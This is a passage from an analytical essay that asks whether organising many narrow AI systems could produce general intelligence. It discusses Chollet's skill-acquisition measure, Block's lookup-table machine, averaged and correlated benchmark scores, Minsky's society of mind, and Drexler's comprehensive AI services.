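Kilov could also insist that a large enough collection would not need to learn, because a person whose brain injury prevents them from forming lasting memories may still be intelligent. That is true of such a person, and it suggests that intelligence does not strictly require lasting learning. But they may still be able to follow the rules of an unfamiliar game while somebody explains them, and a fixed set of modules couldn't do that unless one of them happened to fit. New tasks also keep appearing. Governments keep passing new tax laws, for example, and although the expert accountants struggled with theirs, accountants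 do learn to apply them.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well it turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks that require it to cope with something new. Under this definition, skill is only the product of that process. Chollet says that when an engineer writes a program that solves a puzzle, the intelligence was in the engineer's thinking, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

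To make the definition exact, he measures everything by the length of computer programs. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program S that solves a task well enough, and let H(S | X) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when it gets X for free. Let L be the learner before training, and F the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. The learner's **priors**, meaning the relevant information it has at the start, are

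P = (H(S) − H(S | L)) / H(S).

The task's **generalisation difficulty** for that learner is

D = H(S | F, L) / H(S).

Both lie between 0 and 1. If the simplest program that fits the training examples already solves the task, D is zero, and the task requires no generalisation. **Experience**, E, is the total relevant information that the training steps offer and that the learner has not yet absorbed, again divided by H(S). Each task then adds to the system's intelligence an amount proportional to

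skill × D / (P + E).

The full measure also weights each task by its value and averages over the possible courses of training and over all the tasks in a chosen scope.

Suppose that systems A and B perform equally well on 100 tasks, but A needs 10 examples to become competent at the 101st and B needs 10,000. They would score the same on a test of the first 100 tasks, and also on a test of all 101 once B has had its 10,000 examples, but they would differ on Chollet's measure. Suppose both start with a tenth of the solution, so that their prior knowledge P is 0.1, and each example offers another 0.09. A absorbs everything, so its ten examples give it experience E = 0.9, and P + E = 1. B absorbs so little from each example that the next one still offers it nearly 0.09, and its E ends up near 900. With equal skill and equal generalisation difficulty D, the task adds several hundred times more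 to A's intelligence than to B's. The real gap would probably be wider, because a program that fits 10,000 examples is likely to be close to the solution already, which lowers D for B.

How much this matters depends on how quickly examples arrive. If a new one arrives each day, A is competent in ten days and B in 27 years. If a simulator can produce a thousand a second, B needs ten seconds, and most users would never notice how many examples it needs. Board games can be simulated this way, but examples of a rare disease or a new kind of lawsuit tend to arrive slowly. A collection of slow learners could look very general in fields with plenty of data and be almost useless outside them.

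Chollet also explains why adding more test tasks doesn't solve the problem. If the developers know the tasks in advance, they can produce skill at each one by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. He imagines a table that pairs situations with good actions, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. Given enough data, such a table could master any video game. Testing for more than this requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

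In 2019 Chollet thought neural networks were much like this table. The comparison no longer fits large language models well, because they can learn a new task from a few examples.

Anyone who applies Chollet's formula has to approximate H, because no program can compute it for every input. The result also depends on which tasks are included in the scope. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence (2022)* argues that a more intelligent system, on Chollet's definition, is also more generally intelligent, because it can gain a broader range of skills. That doesn't follow if the scope is narrow, since a program might learn any new board game from three examples and be unable to learn anything else.

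*On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet agrees that other definitions may be valid, and offers his as a useful one for research. So a defender of premise 2 can still use "intelligence" to mean a stock of skills, but can't treat A and B as equals when the 101st task arrives.

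### A machine that only remembers

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of accumulation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything a person might say to it. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and prints its next line. After each further reply from the judge, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far, until the hour ends.

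The machine is built never to give a foolish answer, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person copying the moves can play chess. If programmers instead gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block says, its intelligence would be its own.

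Chollet's formula leads to the same conclusion. The machine contains the whole solution before training starts, so P = 1 and H(S | F, L) is practically zero. D and the machine's intelligence are therefore also practically zero, however large its list of conversations.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. One possible difference in behaviour is that the machine can't answer questions about events after its programmers finished as a well-informed person would. Block considers this case and argues that an intelligent being needn't know the news, and that the programmers could update the list from time to time. If they did, the programmers would be doing the adapting rather than the machine.

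A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasted twenty turns, the machine would need 1000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ stored replies for the last turn alone. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any machine small enough to build that converses this well must therefore work out replies that nobody stored. So although wide competence doesn't amount to intelligence by definition, tests of skill can in practice be good evidence of something more than storage, provided that the range of possible questions is vast and the developers couldn't prepare for them.

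The same reasoning counts against large collections of modules. Unlike a lookup table, each of Kilov's modules can handle new situations, but only within its own field. A chess program, for example, can find a good move in a position that nobody has seen before. To cover an open-ended range of fields with such modules, somebody would have to foresee the fields, much as Block's programmers had to foresee the conversations.

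### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the question's usual premise that human intelligence is general. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and said that this made "AGI" a misnomer. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he later said on a podcast that people only think of themselves as general and that "it's simply an illusion".

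In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, start from evolution, as Moravec does, and conclude that people are specialists who don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. On this view, he seems good only because other people are so much worse. Chollet, who draws a milder conclusion, gives similar examples. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

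Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every possible environment. According to an account carried by Webull, he conceded that any real system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess and modern science.

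Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. The arithmetic supports this. Ten yes-or-no facts can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (a 309-digit number) different rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer. No person or computer could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules, so nothing is general in this sense, and neither Hassabis's argument nor premise 2 requires anything to be.

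Their other theoretical argument, based on the No Free Lunch theorem, has a similar limit. Under this theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. For example, consider guessing the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. Among all possible strings, each opening is followed by a zero as often as by a one, so every method of guessing is right half the time on average. This average gives strings with no pattern the same weight as any others. As Chollet notes, the problems that matter in our universe are not spread evenly like this, and a method can exploit the patterns they share.

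The practical case for specialists is better. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks compete for its capacity, and that AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. They doubt that a single AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either.

There is a statistical argument on the other side, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise even though they favour specialised systems. Take *k* unrelated quantities, with *k* at least three, and one noisy measurement *x*ᵢ of each, where the noise has a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Multiplying every measurement by

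1 − (*k* − 2) / (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₖ²)

gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. This is Stein's paradox. A learner that sees all the data can beat a set of specialists that each see only their own, even when the subjects have nothing to do with one another. The guarantee covers the total and not each estimate separately, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that learning from everything at once may cost far more computing. Neither argument settles which design is better, but the broadly trained models behind most of AI's recent successes suggest that learning many things together has paid off so far.

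Changing the target from generality to specialisation also affects premise 2 less than one might expect. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call it general or to use human intelligence as the benchmark. They also reject any fixed checklist of competencies, because the possible skills are effectively unlimited.

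Yet they recommend building strong specialists and, where necessary, combining them into systems with engineered coordination, which is close to what the advocates of organisation propose. By their own measure, such a system would have to become good at unfamiliar work quickly, not just assign familiar work to the right specialist.

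## What averages and correlations of test scores can show

People who define general intelligence as competence at enough tasks need a way to combine scores from many tests, and the obvious way is to average them. Those who suspect that a machine has a single general ability look instead at whether machines that score well on one test also tend to score well on others. Both methods are informative, but neither can show by itself that a system is general.

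### An average over ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put a number on AGI. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent, so a total of 100 percent means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

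| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
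| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the shape that matches another after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to the colour of an image | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scores are now old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, uses the same table. The 57 percent score is therefore weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform.

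The tests do cover some learning. Storing new information counts for 10 percent, and working out an unstated rule from feedback counts for another 1 percent. GPT-5 scored zero on both. But a system could do that and still reach 89 percent overall, so the total mostly measures skill and only slightly measures what Chollet means by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly points out that a system can have breadth, which here means covering the ten domains, without coping well with new conditions.

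Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead. They write that a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

### Which average fits which claim

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Fourati's alternative uses the generalised mean. For scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ it is

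*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but its limit as *p* approaches 0 is the geometric mean, (*s*₁ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 5 on the tenth.

| Mean | *p* | Result | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 81.5 | How much can the system do if each task needs only one ability? |
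| Geometric | 0 | 67.4 | How reliable is it if each task needs every ability and one failure ruins the task? |
| Harmonic | −1 | 33.3 | How fast is it if the scores are speeds and each task needs equal work from every ability? |
| Minimum | −∞ | 5 | Does it reach a given standard in everything? |

If the scores are treated as chances of success, a system has a 0.9⁹ × 0.05, or about 1.9 percent, chance of completing a task that uses each of the ten abilities once, independently. A system with a 67.4 percent chance at every step, the geometric mean of the scores, would do equally well.

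The choice of mean also affects which improvements raise the score most. If the weak ability improves from 5 to 10, the arithmetic mean rises by only half a point, to 82, while the harmonic mean rises from 33 to 50. If the other nine improve from 90 to 100 instead, the arithmetic mean rises to 90.5 and the harmonic mean only to 34.5.

The arithmetic mean fits Premise 2 best, because that premise requires only competence over enough tasks. The claim that a system could take over somebody's job requires a stricter mean, because most jobs need a mix of abilities. For example, a translator with perfect grammar is still a bad translator if they can't remember the client's instructions.

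Fourati's proposed score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24 (the 58 is one point above the published total). Fourati sees support for these lower figures in the models' results on hard reasoning tests, such as the 10 and 18 percent that two versions of GPT-5 got on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. This support is weak because percentages on different tests have no common scale, so there's no particular reason why they should agree.

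Zeros are also a problem for strict means. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on the number chosen, and making that number a million times smaller would reduce the mean to 4.

The geometric mean also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities, because with fine enough divisions everybody would score zero on something. GPT-4 got full marks on four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero on culture, and Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 6.3 out of 100 for the five. By the same rule, a person with excellent hearing but no ear for music would get about 6 out of 100 for auditory processing.

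Very hard tests can have the same effect. Fourati also applies the method to 17 AI benchmarks and suggests including tests like Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions. Most adults would answer almost none of these questions correctly, so a harmonic mean over such tests would class most adults as not general. Fourati is right that strengths don't always make up for weaknesses, but a strict mean is informative only if the tester fixes the list of abilities in advance and scores each one against what ordinary people can do.

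### The profile of a pool

Suppose an organiser has several systems and assigns all the questions that test a given ability to one of them. On each ability, the pool then scores at most as high as its best member, and only if the organiser picks that member. Choosing a system for each question could in principle do better, as it would have for the eight small models on HellaSwag, but the real routers there gained little.

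Pooling can help a great deal when the members have different weaknesses. If system A scores 90 on five abilities and 10 on the other five, and B has the opposite profile, each has an arithmetic mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 18. If the organiser always chooses the better system for the task, the pair scores 90 on everything, so both means are 90. If it chooses correctly 80 percent of the time, the expected score on each ability is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. This is close to the best case for premise 3, because the pair is far more general than either system even though neither learned anything.

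Pooling AI systems helps only when each has strengths the others lack. A pool of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be no better than GPT-5 alone, which scores at least as high on all ten abilities. The pool would also still lack long-term storage, on which both models score zero. A pool with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but score less than 40 on Fourati's measure.

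The profile of scores can also overstate what a pool of systems can do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that following a film requires sight, hearing and working memory together. A pool with one member that sees well and another that hears well still needs something to connect the face on the screen to the voice.

Combining parts can sometimes make up for an ability that none of them has. Engineers compensate for missing long-term memory by putting very long records into a model's working memory, and they reduce invented facts by giving the model a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that the long records fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. Such a module might well work, but it would add a new ability,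 not just organise existing ones.

### The common factor in AI scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains this. In people, the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A common factor, a single number calculated from all of a person's scores, typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation.

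The pattern is stronger in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variation. They did not determine whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement (what the models had already learned). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a general factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

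In Epoch AI's comparison of 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 between two from different categories. The number of factors behind such correlations is less certain. Ilić and Gignac found one, but an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three, as the *ADELE technical blog* notes.

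A common factor describes differences between models, and it doesn't show how capable any of them is. If every model gained ten points on every test, the correlations would stay the same. A common factor also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. If they all score zero on long-term storage, there are no differences on that test to correlate with other scores.

Release dates explain part of the pattern. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured this with 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47 percent of the variation in scores on a test of school arithmetic problems and 72 percent on a test of graduate-level science. These trends alone would make scores on the two tests correlate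 at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

When Krakauer removed the time trend from all five benchmarks, the share of the common factor fell from 90 to 77 percent, so time does not fully explain the common factor, at least in this small sample. Krakauer also found a weaker common factor among the newest models and interprets this as growing specialisation, but he acknowledges that this group had only four models.

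Size is another shared cause. In Ilić and Gignac's data, models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tended to score higher on the general factor.

### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all.

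If fifty companies each sold a bundle of ten unconnected narrow programs, and richer companies bought better programs of every kind, scores on different tasks would correlate strongly across the bundles. One common factor, which would reflect the companies' budgets, would account for most of the variation, even though improving a bundle's chess program would not improve its translation program. A strong common factor is therefore not evidence for or against the view that an AI system is a collection of skills.

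Epoch AI found what it considers only slight evidence for the contingent world. In its data, the common factor accounted for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker factor, barely distinguishable from noise, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were good at acting over many steps with tools, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

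Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models still had their advantage in software, but that the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. The scores are consistent with skill at coding having eventually carried over to mathematics, but also with Anthropic having worked harder on mathematics.

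### How separate skills can look like one ability

Psychologists have had this argument about people for more than a century. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small skills could produce Spearman's correlations without any general ability. Suppose there are *N* small skills that vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1. One test adds up a random fraction *p* of them and another adds up a random fraction *q*. The tests then share about *pqN* skills, and only the shared ones make the scores vary together. The correlation is

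*pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*).

If each test draws on half of the skills, the correlation between tests is 0.5, close to the average correlation in humans. If each draws on 73 percent, it is 0.73, as in the models Ilić and Gignac studied.

Thomson's model supports building general intelligence out of narrow parts less than it might seem to, because his parts are unlike most narrow systems. Each of his skills is used in many tests, while Deep Blue's formula for scoring chess positions is useful only for chess. If each test relied on a separate specialist, and the specialists had no skills in common, the model would give a correlation of zero between test scores. The model also assumes that the right skills are used for each test, which is the role of organisation in premise 3.

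van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, review the objections to Thomson. Some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, though they should draw on few skills. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share many skills, yet these tests often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are solid, and they think overlap explains at least some of the correlation.

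Their own explanation is mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason about a problem, for instance, and better reasoning helps a child work out what new words mean. If *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i* and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth and the sum runs over the other abilities. The first term is growth that slows near the limit, and the second is the help from other abilities, with strength *M*ᵢⱼ. Growth stops when

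*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

If two abilities have independent and equally variable limits, and each helps the other with strength *c*, their correlation is 2*c*/(1 + *c*²). With *c* = 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, even though no common cause acts on both.

Mutualism is less encouraging than Thomson's model for anyone who wants to connect finished programs, because it says abilities strengthen each other while they develop. If engineers train a chess program and a translator separately and then join them, neither program benefits from the other during training. A single network that learns many subjects at once might get that benefit.

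### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Van der Maas and colleagues report that if all abilities help one another equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor that affects all tests equally. More correlations of the same kind therefore won't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers need to change something and see what else changes.

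Researchers could take several copies of one model, give each the same amount of extra training on a different skill, and retest every copy on every test. If a single ability lies behind the scores, training that raises it should improve all of them. In Thomson's model, another test should improve only as far as it shares skills with the trained one. Under mutualism, the other abilities should gain most later, when they are trained further themselves. In Epoch AI's contingent world, only the trained skill improves. Comparing commercial releases is a poor substitute because companies change model size, data and training methods at once.

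Mutualism, the idea that abilities build one another up, predicts that correlations between them will be weaker early in development. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that *g* is already stable in children from the age of three, though van der Maas and a colleague dispute his reasoning. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* describes work by Rogier Kievit that points towards mutualism. Researchers could test the prediction in AI by training many small models on different mixtures of data and measuring the correlations at several stages of training.

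Epoch AI suggests the easier check of finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and seeing whether scores on it correlate with the common factor. Outsiders would struggle to tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. If scores on such a test did not correlate with the factor, developers could still raise scores on every benchmark they cared about, but they would have to work on each one separately.

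## How organisation is supposed to turn narrow systems into a general one

Premise 3, the claim that a set of narrow systems lacks only organisation, could be true even if AI skills are separate and developers have to build each one individually. The best reason to believe it is that many unfamiliar tasks are new combinations of familiar ones. For example, nobody needs a special program for planning weddings if existing programs can compare prices, read contracts and arrange seating, and something can work out which of these jobs the wedding requires.

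Combining a few skills can let a system do many more tasks. Ten modules can run in 10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,110 sequences of one to three steps. Most would be useless, since a chess program, for example, can't use a translated contract, but the rest may perform many tasks that no single module can.

### From a request to a finished report

An organiser splits a task into parts that its modules can do, finds a capable module for each part, and passes on the work in a form that the module can use. It checks the results, sends bad ones back, and stores results for later steps. It may also store the whole plan in case a similar task comes up. Where different firms own the modules, somebody has to pay for each contribution. Payment draws work towards the modules that do it well, and gives someone a reason to build a module when buyers want something that no existing one can do.

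Checking each step and retrying failures can make a multi-step task much more reliable. If a task has five steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). With a perfect checker and one retry per step, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole task 95 percent. If the checker detects only half of the failures, the whole task succeeds 75 percent of the time.

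Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a financial report, which shows how the work might flow. Suppose a company's revenue rose from $100 million to $120 million while its net income fell from $10 million to $9 million, and a client wants an ordinary analysis. Then suppose the client asks how much of the revenue comes from subscribers who have forgotten to cancel, and none of the four agents has encountered a question like this.

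| Step | Ordinary request | Unfamiliar request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A splits the task | Follows the usual plan for a financial report | **Fails**, because A has no plan and company filings don't give the number |
| Agent B gathers material | Finds market news and filings | Could work if A knew what to ask for |
| Agent C extracts figures | Reads revenue and net income from the filings | Could work on whatever B found |
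| Agent D runs the analysis | Calculates that revenue grew 20 percent and the profit margin fell from 10 to 7.5 percent | Could work if somebody supplied a method |
| Agent A writes the summary | Reports that sales are growing but each sale earns less | May give a fluent answer to a different question |

The client's question can be answered. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer often has to enter the new number or lose the subscription. A jump in cancellations at that point suggests how many people had forgotten they were paying. If the company shares its payment records, B, C and D can already find, extract and compare the figures. They lack only the idea of looking at replaced cards, and it's an open question whether an organiser could keep having such ideas without being general itself.

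The example includes no separate checker. If C misread one year's figures as thousands instead of millions, D would correctly calculate an absurd growth rate. The task is also no longer a good example of one that needs a team. GPT-6 Astra does research online and analyses data, so it could probably do all four jobs.

### Minsky's society of mind

The idea that intelligence comes from organising simple parts is much older than language models. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert built a robot at MIT that looked at structures made of children's blocks and copied them with a mechanical hand. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) recounts that they found no single method good enough even for this, and that it took hundreds of small programs to make the robot work. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape by vision alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects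 it was likely to see.

Minsky turned this experience into a theory of the human mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He calls the mind's parts "agents", but they are far simpler than today's AI agents, each about the size of a small piece of a computer program. In the prologue, he writes that each agent is mindless, but that joining them "in certain very special ways" leads to true intelligence.

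Minsky's example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. An agent named Builder calls on another, Add, to put each block on the tower, and Add calls on others to find a block and move it. Minsky insists that none of the agents may be intelligent, because otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. Whenever an agent's job gets complicated, he replaces the agent with a group of simpler ones. The knowledge of how to build a tower is then in the way the agents switch one another on and off, rather than in any one of them.

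This is the purest version of premise 3, because the parts contribute no general intelligence. Minsky also proposed mechanisms for most of the organiser's jobs. He proposed K-lines for memory. They switch on a set of agents that worked well together before, so that a person facing a similar problem starts with the old solution and what they learned from false starts. He proposed censors and a "B-brain" for checking. Censors block a line of thought that has led to trouble, while the B-brain monitors the rest of the mind and detects, for example, that it's going in circles. When two agents disagree, a manager brings in a third agent with a different view of the problem instead of averaging their answers.

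His strongest psychological evidence concerns children. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that when someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children typically say there is now more water, while older children say the amount is the same. Papert's explanation, which Minsky recounts in *Papert's Principle*, reproduced by Daily Papert, is that the older children have organised their knowledge better. Minsky drew from this the general principle that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from new "administrative" ways of using what one already knows. The students who solved the tumour problem only after a hint fit this principle well, since they already knew the story they needed.

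However, the principle covers only some of the steps, and Minsky accepted that children also develop new kinds of reasoning. His society keeps learning throughout its life by forming new agents, finding general descriptions that fit several examples, and drawing analogies. It therefore gives little support to the idea that a fixed set of finished programs needs only a good manager.

Minsky also thought that communication between agents gets harder as they get narrower. Agents that do different things represent the world differently, and the fewer things an agent does, the less likely another agent is to have anything that corresponds to them. A chess program's evaluation of a position has no counterpart in a program that predicts protein structures. Minsky's agents overcome this by developing together and gradually learning what one another's signals mean, which programs from different companies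 haven't done.

In "Intelligence and Resourcefulness", a section near the end of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky says that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity" and not from any perfect principle. This is nearly the opposite of the view that intelligence means doing more with less. It is hard to tell whether he was right because, as Singh notes, few people have tried to build much of what the book describes. Minsky presented the theory in fragments, with its mechanical details scattered through the text.

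### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) starts from larger parts. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources and in bounded time. A translation program is a service, and so is a program that coordinates other services.

Drexler points out that human organisations already work like this. No single person can run a chemical company, so it employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who learned their subjects separately and need to know little about one another's. He argues that AI has the same reasons to specialise, since much of what a chemist knows is no help with accounts.

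What connects the services is a way of matching tasks to them. Drexler suggests describing each task and each service by a list of numbers, or vector, so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. A common measure of closeness between vectors **a** and **b** is

**a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose that the first number stands for translation and the second for medicine, and that a request to translate a medical report is (0.6, 0.8). A general translator at (1, 0) gets 0.6, while a medical translator at (0.7, 0.7) gets 0.99, so the system chooses the medical translator. Real systems learn vectors with many more numbers. Speed is not a serious obstacle, because an algorithm that Drexler cites can find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

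Such a search always finds a nearest service, even if nothing suitable exists. Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles, with gaps where nobody has developed a service. He proposes filling the gaps with a service that develops new services. It interprets the request, asks for clarification, suggests a design, builds and tests it, and improves it after users respond. It uses a standard way of training a new system if that is enough. Otherwise, a broader and more resource-intensive research service looks for new designs, training methods and data.

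The drawback is the cost of developing a new service. If development costs *F* and each use costs *c*, then *k* uses cost *F*/*k* + *c* each. With *F* = $10,000 and *c* = $1, a task that comes up 10,000 times costs $2 each time, but one that comes up once costs $10,001. CAIS would therefore look very general on common tasks and much less general on rare ones, unless the development service learned efficiently.

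In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". But most of the generality would come from the development service, as it would in any collection with a module that builds new modules. Drexler can reply that development consists of narrower tasks, such as choosing a design or a training method, which narrow services could also share. Experiments would have to show whether they can do all of it. In Epoch AI's experiment, no model invented a training method as good as the human one, which suggests that the most ambitious part of the development service was still missing.

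In 2019 Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it could even mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. That argument is much weaker now that single language models answer questions about chemistry, finance and engineering. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, from the period of GPT-4, still keeps his central idea that general intelligence is a property of flexible systems of services.

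Drexler also describes a translation network that learned to divide its own labour. One component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts started with the same design and came to specialise in different aspects of language during training. This is good evidence that a division of labour can be useful inside an AI system, but the experts and the component that chose them learned together, and nobody had to connect finished programs.

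### Patchwork AGI

Minsky was explaining a mind, and Drexler was describing how a technology might develop. Tomašev and colleagues add a reason why a network of specialists might become general without anybody planning it. The specialists are AI agents with different skills, tools and surrounding software. Shared protocols, orchestrators and markets connect them, and any general ability belongs to the network as a whole.

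The economic argument is that the strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Say that a task costs *g* with the general model and *s* with a specialist, and that finding the specialist, connecting it and checking its work costs *t*. A business saves money by using the specialist if

*s* + *t* < *g*.

With *g* = $1 and *s* = $0.20, the specialist is worth using if the extra cost *t* is less than $0.80. The network stays sparse while these extra costs are high. If they fall almost to zero, many tasks could pass to specialists at about the same time, and Tomašev and colleagues think the network could then become complex very quickly.

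That is why they put so much emphasis on protocols, which are agreed formats for requests and replies. Their examples are the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. If 30 agents all need to exchange work, they could require a separate converter for each of their 435 pairs, whereas with a shared format each agent needs only one connection. But a common format doesn't guarantee a common meaning. Two agents can both send a correctly formatted number headed "revenue" when one means sales before refunds and the other means sales after them.

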